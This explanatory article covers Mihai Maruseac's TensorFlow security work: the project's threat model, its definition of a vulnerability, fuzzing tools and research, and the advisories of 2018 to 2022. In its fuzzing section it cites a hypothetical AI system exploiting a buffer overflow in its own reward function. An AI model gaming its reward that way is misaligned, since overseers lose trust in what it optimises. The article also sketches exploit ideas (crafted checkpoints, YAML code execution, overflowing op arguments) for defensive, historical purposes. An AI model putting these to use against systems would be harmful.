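# Mihai Maruseac's security work on TensorFlow: fuzzing, advisories and the rules for what counts as a vulnerability

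## TensorFlow's first security rules and the team Maruseac built

Mihai Maruseac is a software engineer who created and led the security team of TensorFlow, Google's open-source framework for building and running machine-learning models. Many applications share its code. For example, a speech recogniser and a medical image classifier use different models, but both may rely on TensorFlow for matrix multiplication, image decoding and file loading, so a flaw there can become a flaw in both. In 2021 and 2022 the project published 370 security advisories, its own public notices of vulnerabilities. Most of them concern ordinary programming errors, such as a missing size check, rather than problems specific to machine learning.

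### How TensorFlow runs a model

Google released TensorFlow in 2015. A developer usually works in Python, and the Python code describes a calculation as a set of operations, or ops: multiply these two matrices, decode this image, add these numbers. Data passes between ops as tensors, which are arrays with a shape. A batch of 32 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, for instance, is a tensor of shape 32 × 224 × 224 × 3. The ops and the connections between them form the computation graph. TensorFlow's runtime works through the graph and for each op calls a kernel, the compiled C++ code that carries the op out. (Since version 2, ops by default run one at a time as the Python code calls them, a style known as eager mode. There are still C++ kernels underneath.)

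TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model's graph and its parameters, which are the numbers learned in training. A checkpoint stores only the parameter values. TensorFlow Lite, the edition for phones and small devices, has its own file format and kernels. Anyone who downloads a complete model therefore gets a list of operations to run as well as the parameters.

Most of the problems start in the C++ layer. A C++ program reserves a block of memory and then reads and writes it by position, and the language does not by default check that the position lies inside the block. If a kernel has room for ten numbers and receives the index 5,000, it reads whatever is there, or the operating system kills the process. An out-of-bounds write is worse, because the overwritten bytes may determine which code runs next. Kernels are prone to these errors because many of their arguments are sizes, indices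 or shapes that someone else supplied. Multiplying sizes can also cause an integer overflow. A tensor of shape 65,536 × 65,536 has 2³² elements, which wraps around to 0 in an unsigned 32-bit integer. A kernel that reserves memory according to the wrapped product and then fills it according to the real shape will write far past the end of the block.

A simple input can be enough to trigger a bug. GCVE's *CWE-125*, a listing of out-of-bounds reads, includes a TensorFlow Lite bug numbered CVE-2021-29590. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The Minimum and Maximum kernels compare two tensors and stretch the smaller one to match the larger. If either tensor was empty, the stretching code could read memory outside the tensor's data.

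Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) warned about this kind of error in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, well before TensorFlow had many advisories. They examined TensorFlow and two other frameworks, Caffe and Torch, and counted more than 887,000 lines of code in TensorFlow 1.2.1, which also depended on 97 Python modules. Their best demonstration used OpenCV, an image library. OpenCV set aside 1,024 bytes for the colour table of a BMP image but took the number of colours from the image file, where an attacker can write any number. With a crafted image, the researchers made a sample Caffe program open a remote shell, which gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

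They had less evidence about TensorFlow. Only two of their 15 CVEs involved it, and both were denial-of-service bugs in Python modules that TensorFlow applications used, not in TensorFlow's own code. One was in numpy, a numerical library whose `pad()` function looped forever when given an empty vector, so a crafted sound file could hang a sample sound classifier.

### Models as programs

TensorFlow addressed these risks in a policy file, SECURITY.md, whose main text existed by 2019. The file serves as a threat model, describing who might attack, what they control, and which harms the software is meant to prevent. TensorFlow published it without an author's name, so there is no basis for crediting Maruseac with particular passages.

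The policy's central rule is that "TensorFlow models are programs". A model's graph can contain operations that read and write files, send data over the network or start other processes, and they run with all the permissions of the TensorFlow process. TensorFlow does not run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Under this rule, loading a stranger's model is closer to running a stranger's installer than to opening a spreadsheet. The policy included advice to run untrusted models only inside a sandbox, such as nsjail, a Google tool for Linux.

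How much an attacker can do depends on what the attacker supplies. Kernels and Python code can obviously do anything a program can. This is less obvious for a stored graph, but TensorFlow's first security rules told users to assume that it also amounts to arbitrary code, because the available ops are so powerful. The rules acknowledged that allowing only a short list of ops could work in theory, but still recommended the sandbox. Later research supports this caution. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu (2025) used 20 of TensorFlow's own functions to build attacks that leaked files and opened a shell, and none of the model scanners tested caught them.

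Untrusted checkpoints can also be dangerous, even though they hold only numbers. The policy includes the example of a service that lets customers upload parameters for a fixed model to compare how well different sets perform. The operator wrote the graph, and customers can't change it. The graph contains a `tf.cond`, an op that runs one of two branches depending on a condition, and the condition depends on a `tf.Variable`, a value stored in the checkpoint. Suppose the graph continues its normal calculations when the value is 1 and overwrites a file when it is 0. The operator's own checkpoint has a 1 there, so the second branch never runs in testing. A customer can trigger the overwrite by uploading a checkpoint with a 0 there, without changing the graph.

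The weakness in this example is in the operator's graph, and TensorFlow itself has not malfunctioned. Under the policy, an operator who accepts checkpoints from outside must audit the graph carefully and should still run it in a sandbox.

Ordinary inputs, such as an image to classify, give an attacker the least control. A developer can write a model that handles hostile inputs safely if there are no bugs, but TensorFlow warned against relying on that. It made a comparison with Python, where a careful script can process text from strangers, but a bug in the interpreter or a library can still make it unsafe. As an example, TensorFlow linked to the numpy flaw from the list that Xiao and colleagues had compiled.

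The rule also explains the policy's strictest instruction, which is that operators must keep the whole `tf.train.Server` cluster on an isolated network. This server lets several machines share one TensorFlow computation. For speed, the default version has no authorisation step and sends its messages unencrypted. It accepts connections from anywhere and executes any graph it receives. If a graph is equivalent to arbitrary code, anybody who can reach the server can run arbitrary code on it without exploiting a bug.

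ModelServer, the program that answers requests to a finished model, also lacks built-in authentication, but it runs only the graphs its operator has loaded. A stranger can therefore choose the inputs but not the graphs. The policy permits operators to expose ModelServer to an untrusted network if they have carefully audited those graphs.

### The early definition of a vulnerability

TensorFlow lets models write files and use up memory, so it cannot treat every harmful outcome as a security bug in TensorFlow itself. Its policy instead judges each op against that op's specification. If a `FileWriter` writes a file, the project has nothing to fix, because that is what the op is meant to do. But `MatMul` should only multiply matrices, so being able to use it to execute binary code is a vulnerability.

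The TensorFlow project does not count running out of memory as a vulnerability if the library stops cleanly, with an exception in Python or an error status in C++. For example, the op `tf.tile` repeats a tensor a given number of times, and a large enough number can require more memory than the machine has. An attacker could use such a request to crash a badly prepared service, but the vulnerability would then be in the service rather than in TensorFlow.

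Under the general rule for everything else, TensorFlow behaved incorrectly if it accessed memory it did not own or terminated uncleanly, and a bug that led to either was a vulnerability. The first condition covers out-of-bounds reads and writes. The second is much broader and includes the failure of a CHECK, an internal assertion in the C++ code that stops the whole process when its condition is false. Programmers write these assertions to catch their own mistakes, but if a user's argument can make one fail, the user can crash the program.

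This definition is in tension with the rule about models. The project itself said that someone who controls the graph can already do roughly what the TensorFlow process can do. Such a person gains little by passing a negative number to an obscure op and crashing the process. The crash still counted as a vulnerability because the general rule was based on how the code failed, not on who could make it fail. The policy asked reporters for an attack scenario explaining who could exploit the bug and what they would gain, but mainly to speed up the assessment.

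The broad rule is still easy to defend, because TensorFlow's developers cannot know which ops a given application exposes to strangers. Even when a public ModelServer runs a well-audited graph, users' inputs reach the kernels, and one malformed request that kills the process cuts off every other user. But the rule also made a missing check in almost any kernel reportable as a security flaw. Years later, after a surge of such reports, the project narrowed its definition of a vulnerability.

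The early policy was also generous to reporters in its response times. Emails went to "a small security team", which promised to acknowledge each one within one business day and reply in more detail within seven days. A later version of the policy contains neither promise.

### Maruseac's route to TensorFlow

Maruseac came to this work from privacy research. He holds a doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Boston in differential privacy, a mathematical method that adds a measured amount of random noise to a computation's results so that they reveal very little about any one person in the data. He then worked at LeapYear Technologies, a startup that applied the method to machine learning and is now part of Snowflake, a data company. Patent Leaderboard's *Mihai Maruseac* lists him as a co-inventor on three LeapYear patents issued in 2019. It lists three more for 2020, including one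 on machine learning with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees.

*λ Mihai λ Maruseac λ*, the recruiting site Weekday's version of his professional profile, lists doctoral study from 2013 to 2017, LeapYear from 2016 to 2018, and Google from 2018. It also lists a year as a Linux kernel programmer in Bucharest, in 2011 and 2012. Kernel programming is closer to the memory errors in TensorFlow's C++ code than anything in differential privacy.

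Maruseac's biographies agree on his role at TensorFlow, but they are speaker and profile pages and probably all come from him. According to his Sessionize page, he "created and led" the TensorFlow Security team. In his Scientific Python forum profile, he writes that he built the team and also led the open-source TensorFlow team for a time. He later worked on supply-chain security and model signing at Google, then joined OpenAI.

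None of these accounts says when the team was founded. SciPy's *Mihai Maruseac* (2025) places it after his move to Google, so 2018 is the earliest possible year. The project's channel for security reports may be older than his arrival, since the reporting address's encryption key, printed in the policy, has a creation date of 26 January 2018. It is unclear whether the "small security team" behind that address was his from the start.

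### The advisories of 2018 to 2020

A few weeks before that stamp, TechNode (2017) reported that Blade, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent, had found a serious flaw while reviewing TensorFlow's code and had told Google. Yang Yong, the head of Blade, said a hacker could probably take control of a robot whose designers had used the vulnerable component. The oldest entry in TensorFlow's own advisory table is less alarming. It lists an out-of-bounds read in versions up to 1.4, which is credited to Blade and has no advisory number. This may well be the bug in the news report.

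Six numbered advisories followed in 2018, all credited to Blade. Their titles concern the handling of files: BMP and GIF images, a checkpoint's metadata, a configuration file, the model format of TensorFlow Lite, and an outdated copy of Snappy, a compression library. None of the titles mentions code execution. The project published only two advisories in 2019. Baidu's security lab reported another GIF bug, and project staff found a heap buffer overflow (an out-of-bounds access in dynamically reserved memory) in the op `UnsortedSegmentSum`. The advisory for the overflow was the first numbered one with an op in its title.

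In 2020 the number of advisories rose to 34, and many of the new titles name ops rather than file formats. Of the 34, 27 credit the Aivul Team of Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company. Ten of those 27 also mention variant analysis, the search for other instances of a reported bug. For example, the advisory on a buffer overflow in the op `RaggedCountSparseOutput` credits only the Aivul Team, while the next five, on the same op and its close relatives, also credit variant analysis.

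Half of the 2020 advisories concern bugs that were already present in version 1.15, from 2019, so the fourfold rise over the total for the previous two years partly reflects people finding errors that had been there for several releases. But 13 affect only versions 2.2 and 2.3, both released in 2020, so new code was also introducing errors of the same kind. The counts do not measure Maruseac's own output, because the table credits the people who reported a bug, not those who fixed it.

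Most of the 2020 advisories came late in the year. An earlier version of the TensorFlow table has only one entry for 2020, a crash when converting a Python string to a 16-bit number, which project staff found themselves. The same directory already held a folder named `fuzzing`, after the technique of running code on many generated inputs to find those that crash it.

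## How fuzzing found bugs in TensorFlow

In January 2017, the blog post *Finding Bugs in TensorFlow with LibFuzzer* (2017) described one programmer's attempt to fuzz TensorFlow. The programmer, who was spending a year at Google, got the idea partly from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine-learning systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a system that exploits a buffer overflow in its own reward function, the code that scores its behaviour. A sandbox would not prevent this, because the system doesn't have to break out of it. The programmer wondered whether fuzzing could find such errors before a system exploited them, and connected some of TensorFlow's kernels to the fuzzer libFuzzer.

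### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

A fuzz target is a single function that connects the fuzzer to the code under test. It turns a block of bytes into a call to that code. The fuzzer runs the function repeatedly with different bytes.

libFuzzer usually starts from a corpus, a collection of example inputs such as valid PNG images, and mutates them by changing, adding or removing bytes. The compiler has put markers throughout the tested program, so after each run the fuzzer can see which parts of the code the input reached. If an input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and mutates it further. It discards most of the rest.

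This feedback greatly reduces the number of guesses needed. Suppose a parser checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. Random guessing gets all four right about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs only a few thousand tries, because each correct byte gets the parser further and the fuzzer keeps the input that did so.

The fuzzer also has to detect errors. An out-of-bounds read often has no visible effect, so developers compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that checks for illegal behaviour as the program runs. AddressSanitizer, the usual choice for memory errors, stops the process at the first bad access and prints the location. The fuzzer saves the input that caused the error, so developers can replay it while they fix the bug, then add it to the corpus to catch the bug if it returns.

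Wrong answers are much harder to catch than crashes. If a kernel multiplies two matrices incorrectly, a tester needs a trusted second implementation to notice. The 2017 author had none and looked for crashes, starting with the image decoders because they take a single input and example files are easy to find. Fuzzing found bugs in the PNG and JPEG decoders, in a function that converts text to numbers, and in the parser for TensorProto, a format for storing tensors. It also found places where a bad argument ended the whole process instead of returning an error to the caller. TensorFlow's early policy counted these as vulnerabilities.

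### TensorFlow's own fuzzers

By 2020 TensorFlow's advisory page had a "Fuzzing Status" label. In an April post on the project's blog, Pak (2021) explained how contributors could write a fuzzer in Python. These fuzzers run on OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that fuzzes open-source projects continuously, which helps because a fuzzer tries more inputs the longer it runs.

For Python code, OSS-Fuzz uses Atheris, an engine based on libFuzzer. The contributor writes a short file with a function, `TestCode(data)`, that Atheris calls with changing data. In Pak's simplest example, the function passes the data to `tf.constant`, which creates a tensor. The file needs no code for catching failures, because OSS-Fuzz detects and reports them. The contributor then registers the file as a `tf_py_fuzz_target`, the project's label for Python fuzz targets, and checks that it builds in OSS-Fuzz's environment.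 The service's build script includes every Python fuzzer in the TensorFlow repository.

Many ops need more structured input than a block of bytes, such as a list of integers for one argument and a true-or-false flag for the next. TensorFlow's `FuzzingHelper` class generates such arguments, and Pak's example is a fuzzer for the op `SparseCountSparseOutput`.

OSS-Fuzz's configuration file for the Python fuzzers, a project called tensorflow-py, lists one of Maruseac's Google colleagues as the main contact and has Maruseac on the automatic copy list. The file is undated and does not show who wrote the fuzzers. One version of TensorFlow's fuzzing folder also has C++ targets for small helper functions, such as one that replaces text in a string, and a subfolder for ops.

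The Python fuzzers may have run without coverage information from TensorFlow's C++ code, which would have been a serious handicap. In May 2025 a user asked on GitHub why tensorflow-py did not compile all of TensorFlow with the markers that Atheris needs to follow C++ code. Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Tensorflow* (2025) summarises the exchange, including a reply that compiling so large a library might run out of time or memory. Without those markers, Atheris records only which Python code ran. A direct call to an op runs much the same Python code whatever the arguments are, so the fuzzer gets little information about what happened in the kernel and is close to choosing inputs at random. Pak's template switches on Python coverage and does not mention C++ coverage. That is consistent with the user's description, but it doesn't show how OSS-Fuzz compiled TensorFlow in 2021.

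It is unclear whether TensorFlow's fuzzers still run in 2026. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found with fuzz targets written or improved by AI, including one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AI-written targets would remove one limit of the 2021 set-up, in which somebody had to write a file by hand for each function. According to Google's *From finding to fixing*, OSS-Fuzz now also generates and tests patches for memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects.

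### Seven advisories for one op

`SparseCountSparseOutput` counts how often each value occurs in a sparse tensor, which stores only its non-empty entries. The tensor keeps the position of each entry in `indices`, its content in `values`, and the size of the whole tensor in `dense_shape`. A table with a million cells but only two filled cells needs just two positions, two values and the table's dimensions.

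Each position needs one value and as many coordinates as the tensor has dimensions, and it must lie inside the tensor. Someone who calls the op directly can break any of these rules, so the kernel has to check them.

TensorFlow's table has seven advisories that name this op:

| Advisory | Problem | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| TFSA-2020-018 | Heap buffer overflow from invalid indices | Qihoo 360, variant analysis |
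| TFSA-2020-019 | Crash from invalid splits | Qihoo 360, variant analysis |
| TFSA-2021-009 | Segfault | Baidu |
| TFSA-2021-107 | Segfault | Project staff |
| TFSA-2021-188 | Out-of-bounds read | Qihoo 360 |
| TFSA-2022-019 | Integer overflow leading to a crash | University of Virginia |
| TFSA-2022-020 | Heap overflow | University of Virginia |

(A segfault is a crash in which the operating system kills a process for touching memory it may not use.)

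Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2022-21740 tensorflow* reprints the advisory's example, a call with a tensor of one row and one column. The only valid position is (0, 0), but the call supplies (−1, −1). The kernel failed to reject the negative position, which caused a heap overflow.

TFSA-2022-019 has a different cause. According to OSV's *CVE-2022-21738* (2022), a calculation inside the op could overflow, and the kernel then used the wrong result when it reserved memory. A check for negative positions alone would not have prevented this.

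The project's own fuzzing probably accounts for one of the seven. NIST's *CVE-2021-29619 Detail* reproduces the wording of TFSA-2021-107, which says that invalid arguments "(e.g., discovered via fuzzing)" cause a segfault. The fix was released in version 2.5.0, the month after Pak's post. Her example fuzzer may have found the bug, but the advisory does not identify the fuzzer.

Three more advisories on the op followed, all from outside researchers, probably because each fix dealt with one broken rule and left others unchecked. Random arguments are also a poor way to find the remaining bugs. If `indices` and `values` have random lengths, the lengths will usually differ, and a kernel that checks them first will reject the call before it reaches the arithmetic behind TFSA-2022-019. Every added check makes it harder for random input to get further. Without C++ coverage data, a fuzzer also has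 no way to identify which inputs came close to triggering a bug.

Other projects have had a similar experience. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes Exiv2, a C++ library for image metadata. A GitHub researcher began helping with Exiv2's security in 2021, and the project then joined OSS-Fuzz, but it still had undiscovered bugs years later.

Maruseac gave a 35-minute keynote, *Enhancing TensorFlow Security* (Maruseac, 2022), at the openSUSE Conference on 2 June 2022. According to the abstract, the talk covers why machine learning needs security practices and how the project develops TensorFlow to be secure. The abstract names two techniques, fuzzing and "code transformations", but doesn't explain the second. Programmers normally use that term for automatic rewriting of source code, which could replace an unsafe pattern in many kernels at once, without a separate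 report for each. That would suit a problem like this one, but the abstract doesn't mention this op or any other.

### Testing kernels directly

*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a tool built by researchers at Brown University and Columbia University, fuzzes the C++ kernels directly. The argument types are declared in the C++ code, so the fuzzer can use them to generate valid calls. Python functions accept arguments of almost any type, so a fuzzer working from Python either wastes many calls on the wrong types or needs a person to specify the right ones.

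IvySyn searches TensorFlow's source for kernels and inserts fuzzing code into each one. It then runs the project's existing unit tests. When a test reaches a kernel, the inserted code calls that kernel repeatedly with altered arguments. Because the test has already set everything up, the kernel runs under normal conditions. After a crash, IvySyn writes a short Python program that triggers the same crash through a public function. This saves maintainers from having to work out whether a user could reach the bug.

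IvySyn picks the altered arguments from a fixed list. Christou and colleagues studied about 240 earlier TensorFlow CVEs, along with bug reports for PyTorch, the main rival framework. They found that the crashes often came from edge cases such as huge or negative numbers, empty tensors and tensors with many dimensions. IvySyn tries combinations of these and ignores code coverage.

Christou and colleagues compared IvySyn with Atheris on 308 TensorFlow kernels, with up to 20 minutes for each kernel. Over five runs, IvySyn found a median of 71 crashes in about nine hours. Atheris found 35 when it guessed types as usual. When the researchers gave it type information from IvySyn, it found 59 but needed about 85 hours. The time limit probably favours IvySyn, which first tries the inputs most likely to cause crashes, while OSS-Fuzz can keep running for months. Still, the researchers found that coverage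 feedback rarely led Atheris to a crash that IvySyn's list of inputs had missed. Across all runs, the tools together crashed 87 kernels, and IvySyn crashed 80 of them.

A second comparison showed that IvySyn misses some crashes. It was tested against DocTer, an older tool that relies on experts to describe the valid arguments for each function. On 125 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn produced 10 working crash programs that DocTer did not, and DocTer produced 7 that IvySyn did not. DocTer found some of those 7 by changing settings that IvySyn never alters.

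In its full run on TensorFlow 2.6, IvySyn fuzzed 412 kernels, found crashes in 103 and generated Python programs that reproduced the crashes in 86 of them. An attacker could use most of those 86 only for denial of service. Fifty-six were aborts, which a failed CHECK triggers, 18 came from null pointers (addresses that point to nothing) and four came from arithmetic errors such as division by zero. The other eight were more dangerous because an attacker might use them to read or change memory. PyTorch produced no aborts because its code does not abort when a check fails, so a framework's bug count depends partly on how its programmers handle errors.

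Christou and colleagues state that they followed TensorFlow's and PyTorch's disclosure guidelines. The developers confirmed and fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities across the two projects and assigned 39 CVEs. TensorFlow's table credits Brown researchers in 42 advisories from 2022. The last three came with a later release, and the other 39 may well match the 39 CVEs, but the table doesn't mention IvySyn.

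### Testing whole models

Atheris and IvySyn both test ops one at a time. *AIModel-Mutator* (Feng and Hu, 2021), presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in November 2021, argues that this misses "deep" vulnerabilities, which appear only when the surrounding model has put the program into a particular state. Feng and Hu's team, from Baidu and the University of California, Riverside, built a tool that alters entire models.

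AIModel-Mutator loads a saved model and changes its graph by swapping ops and altering their arguments while keeping data types and shapes compatible. Random changes to the bytes of the file would achieve little, because TensorFlow would reject the file as malformed. The tool tends to use values that often cause trouble, such as empty tensors and dimensions of zero. The talk's slides, by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2021), also point to tensors whose parts must agree, such as sparse tensors, which is the same weakness as in `SparseCountSparseOutput`.

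The team generated models for 66 known TensorFlow CVEs and found six new vulnerabilities in version 2.4.3. Feng and Hu write in their abstract that fuzzers that test single functions cannot find at least four of the six, and that Google's TensorFlow security team confirmed the findings. The slides include no direct comparison with such a fuzzer, so the claim about those four is supported mainly by the argument about context.

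How much these bugs matter depends on who can trigger them. The slides list a malicious developer who publishes a harmful model as a possible threat, and mark it as an open question. Since TensorFlow treats models as programs, such a developer hardly needs a memory bug. Two of the four deep bugs are harder to dismiss because they occur during inference, when a finished model processes an input. Feng and Hu warn that an attacker could crash the system with a crafted input.

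### Who reported the bugs

Two Chinese companies found most of the vulnerabilities in TensorFlow's 2021 advisories. Of the 200 advisories in the project's table for that year, 90 credit only Qihoo 360, 84 credit only Baidu and two credit both. Project staff found 10, and another 10 came from public reports on GitHub. In 2022 the two companies' share fell from 176 of 200 to 23 of 170, and universities became the main source. Brown is credited in 42 advisories, two people from Singapore Management University in 18, the University of Virginia in 11 and the Beijing Institute of Technology in 10, with a few advisories counted more than once. Project staff found 39.

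The table rarely lists how a bug was found, so it can't show how much of the surge came from fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz probably had a modest share. Even if it had found every bug credited to project staff, that would be 49 of the 370 advisories in the two years. But advisories are a poor measure of what OSS-Fuzz achieved, because when a fuzzer catches a bug in new code before a release, developers can fix it without publishing anything.

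Thirty of the 39 internal finds of 2022 are consecutive entries in the table, from TFSA-2022-030 to -059. Most of them concern the code that reads, checks or optimises a graph before the ops execute, whereas outsiders mostly reported faults in individual ops. According to TFSA-2022-057, an attacker could alter a SavedModel on disk so that TensorFlow crashes, or in some cases reads and writes out of bounds, while converting the graph to another internal format. The project explains in this advisory, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces as *Out of bounds read in Tensorflow*, that fuzzing uncovered these problems and that there might be more. Fuzzing of model files could also explain many of the other 29 entries, but this can't be confirmed from their titles.

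## The advisories of 2021 and 2022 and how they were handled

TensorFlow published 200 security advisories in 2021 and 170 in 2022. They came out in seven batches, each tied to a new version of the framework. The affected versions in TensorFlow's advisory table show which batch each advisory belongs to:

| Version with the fixes | Released | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | May 2021 | 108 |
| 2.6 | August 2021 | 58 |
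| 2.7 | November 2021 | 34 |
| 2.8 | February 2022 | 59 |
| 2.9 | May 2022 | 25 |
| 2.10 | September 2022 | 59 |
| 2.11 | November 2022 | 27 |

CVE databases have slightly different totals from the project's table. stack.watch, which tracks vulnerabilities by product, and the CVE list of Debian, a Linux distribution, both have 201 for 2021 and 164 for 2022. The extra entry in 2021 is CVE-2021-35958, a way to overwrite files, which has no counterpart in the project's table.

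The gap of six in 2022 arose because the project sometimes filed a new advisory under an old CVE number. The release notes for TensorFlow 2.7.1, a patch release that accompanied 2.8, list three fixes with 2021 numbers. SabrePC's *A Look at TensorFlow 2.9* reprints the 2.9 release notes, which list a fourth. Two advisories in the 2.11 batch, on the ops `SobolSample` and `TensorListScatter`, have almost the same titles as two in the 2.10 batch and probably share their CVE numbers.

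The totals also depend on how the team grouped the bugs. In the 2.5 batch, seven advisories, not counting those for TensorFlow Lite, each cover a division by zero in a convolution op (one that slides a small filter over an image). The 2.6 batch has a single advisory for the same error in "most convolution operators".

### From report to advisory

Most reports were supposed to come by email, though some advisories began as public issues on GitHub. Under TensorFlow's policy, the team first confirmed the bug and judged its severity. It warned any outside service that it knew needed protection before the bug became public. It then drafted an advisory in private, fixed the bug and looked for workarounds.

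Next, the team cherry-picked the fix into every release that was at most a year old; that is, they applied that one change from the main code without bringing in new features. They then published the patch releases, notified the project's mailing list and made the advisory public. They credited the reporter unless the reporter asked not to be named.

Copying the fixes multiplied the work, because the team had four branches to patch for the 2.8 batch, from 2.5 to 2.8. Going by the affected versions in the table, the 59 advisories required about 220 patches, and the notes for 2.7.1 alone list 57 fixes. The team also had to allow for differences between versions. For example, it left out 2.8 when it copied a later fix for an overflow in `tf.keras.losses.poisson`, because the behaviour of Eigen, a mathematics library, changed between 2.8 and 2.9.

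Maruseac's best-documented role in this process is coordinating the releases. On 12 May 2022, Maruseac told groups that build and extend TensorFlow to expect new versions in about four days, with fixes for 25 vulnerabilities (*Incoming TensorFlow patch releases*, 2022). A similar notice that Maruseac forwarded on 28 January announced fixes for 59. Both numbers match the table.

The notices gave the number of bugs at each level of severity but did not describe them, so recipients could plan an update without learning how to attack anyone. But Maruseac also mentioned that the fixes were already in the public release branches, where a determined reader could have worked out some of the bugs before the patched versions were available. The team's policy was to commit the fixes as close together as possible to keep this period short.

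The number of advisories or fixes he wrote is harder to establish. Exploit Intel, a site that collects vulnerability data, has 110 TensorFlow entries under his name, many or all of them labelled "writeup". These entries suggest that he wrote or published a large share of the advisories, but there is not one entry per advisory, because a single bug from 2020 accounts for at least five. The official CVE records link to the commits that fixed the bugs but do not name the programmers.

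### Removing YAML support

Keras, TensorFlow's main interface for building models, could save a description of a model's layers in YAML, a text format common in configuration files. TensorFlow read the description back with `yaml.unsafe_load`. A YAML file can name a Python function and its arguments, and `unsafe_load` calls that function while reading the file. An attacker could therefore hide a command in a model description, and the command would run when somebody loaded the description.

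The project had grounds to accept this report, even though TensorFlow models are programs and users should not load a stranger's model outside a sandbox. Its policy was also to judge each operation by what it was supposed to do, and reading a list of layers is not supposed to run commands. A cautious user might even have opened the file to inspect the model before deciding whether to run it.

The bug became CVE-2021-37678. According to MITRE's official record, *Arbitrary code execution due to YAML deserialization* (2021), the number was reserved on 29 July 2021 and the details came out two weeks later. In that record, the bug scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, which counts as critical. The score is based on the attack needing no action by the victim, although somebody has to load the file. Changing that one setting lowers the score to 8.6, which counts as high.

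The team removed YAML support instead of repairing it because, it said, the format "requires a significant amount of work". It also removed support from versions 2.5.1, 2.4.3 and 2.3.4. This broke any program that relied on YAML models, which users don't usually expect from a patch release. The removal was still reasonable because YAML offered such a direct way to run code, especially as Keras could also save the description as JSON, a simpler text format that holds only data.

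A bug in `saved_model_cli`, a command-line tool for inspecting and running SavedModels, shows the risk of keeping a dangerous feature for compatibility. The tool passed user input to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. The project published one advisory about this in the 2.7 batch and another in the 2.9 batch. GCVE's *Google TensorFlow 2.9.0 Release Candidate 1* reproduces the explanation for the second, which is that the maintainers had kept a path that still called `eval` because several of their tests used numpy expressions as arguments. They then removed that path too.

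The project also removed a much larger body of code in 2022, the code for boosted trees. These are models that add up the results of many small decision trees, and five advisories in the 2.6, 2.7 and 2.8 batches name them in their titles. In the release notes for 2.9, reprinted in GitClear's *TensorFlow* (2022), the project announced that it had deleted all this code because of security issues and told users to switch to a separate library, TensorFlow Decision Forests.

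### When a large request becomes a vulnerability

The policy's example of something that was not a vulnerability was an oversized `tf.tile` request that made TensorFlow run out of memory and stop with a clean error. In November 2021 the project published TFSA-2021-196, an advisory about an oversized `tf.tile` request. This was consistent with the policy because the request crashed the process instead.

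The crash began with an integer overflow when TensorFlow multiplied the tensor's dimensions. If the product were stored in a signed 8-bit integer, which holds only the numbers from −128 to 127, the element count of a 16 × 10 tensor would wrap around from 160 to 160 − 256 = −96. A negative size is easy to spot, but the count for a 20 × 13 tensor would wrap around from 260 to 4, which looks valid. A program that allocated memory based on that count would reserve room for four elements and then write 260.

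TensorFlow uses signed 64-bit integers, which go up to about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. CERT.dk's *ghsa-2p25-55c9-h58q* (2021) reprints the advisory's example, which repeats a one-element tensor 100 million times along each of three dimensions. The output would have 10²⁴ elements. Ordinary wrap-around would turn this number into about 2 × 10¹⁸, which is positive and wrong, like the 4 above. TensorFlow avoided this error because a CHECK detected the overflow, but the failed CHECK stopped the process.

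A request for 10¹⁵ elements would have fitted into the integer but not into an ordinary machine's memory. TensorFlow should then return an error, which the calling program can catch and move on to the next request. With 10²⁴ elements, the program cannot catch the failure. The difference matters to someone running a public service, even though the attacker has done almost the same thing in both cases.

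The project fixed the bug in version 2.7.0 and, according to the US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2021-41198*, planned to add the fix to 2.6.1, 2.5.2 and 2.4.4. The same batch included similar advisories for `tf.range` and `tf.image.resize`, and a broader one, CVE-2021-41197, for ops given very large tensor shapes. CVE-2021-41197 is one of the numbers the project used again in 2022, in both the 2.8 and 2.9 batches. Programmers had written similar calculations in many parts of the code, and the first fixes did not reach all of them.

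### Slower promises to reporters

The TensorFlow team at first promised to acknowledge reports within one business day and reply in detail within seven days. In a later version of the policy, the team cited its size and the volume of reports, and promised only to take in each one as quickly as it could. It would set less serious reports aside between a branch cut, when the project splits a new version off from the main code, and the final release, and fix those bugs together with a quarterly release. Only high-impact bugs would get an acknowledgement and patches on a faster schedule.

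The timetable for version 2.8 illustrates the possible delay. In the forum thread *TensorFlow r2.8 branch cut, December 16*, the developers postponed the cut to the following week because of problems with Python 3.10 on Windows. The final version came out in early February. Under the later rule, a minor report arriving just after the cut would have waited about six weeks before the team took it up. The fix would have come with version 2.9 in mid-May, nearly five months after the report.

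The wording probably changed in the second half of 2022, but the evidence is weak. The later text comes from an undated copy of TensorFlow in Android's source code. Another copy of Android's TensorFlow directory contains *Release 2.11.0*, an unfinished draft of the notes for that version, which came out in November 2022, but the two copies may not be the same age.

The team had been batching fixes since at least May 2021, so the new text partly described existing practice. The bigger change was for reporters, who could no longer expect an answer by a certain day. The project later cut back on backporting fixes too. In release notes quoted by ecosyste.ms, it told users it would no longer patch vulnerabilities in that version and that they should upgrade or apply the patches themselves.

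### Severity and volume

Most of the advisories describe crashes rather than ways to take over a computer. In the 2.10 batch, 36 of the 59 titles mention a CHECK failure and another 13 mention a segfault. Only three mention an out-of-bounds read or write, all in TensorFlow Lite or its edition for microcontrollers. To trigger the typical crash, an attacker must control an argument of a particular op, such as the shape of a tensor. Someone who can only submit a photograph to a finished model usually can't do that.

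In Maruseac's notices for the 2.8 and 2.9 batches, the project rated two bugs critical, 11 high, 38 moderate and 33 low. Public databases often rate the bugs as more severe. On stack.watch, the average CVSS score rose from 6.62 for the bugs of 2021 to 7.17 for those of 2022, and scores of 7 and above count as high. The figures are not directly comparable, because the site covers the whole year and Maruseac's notices cover only two batches.

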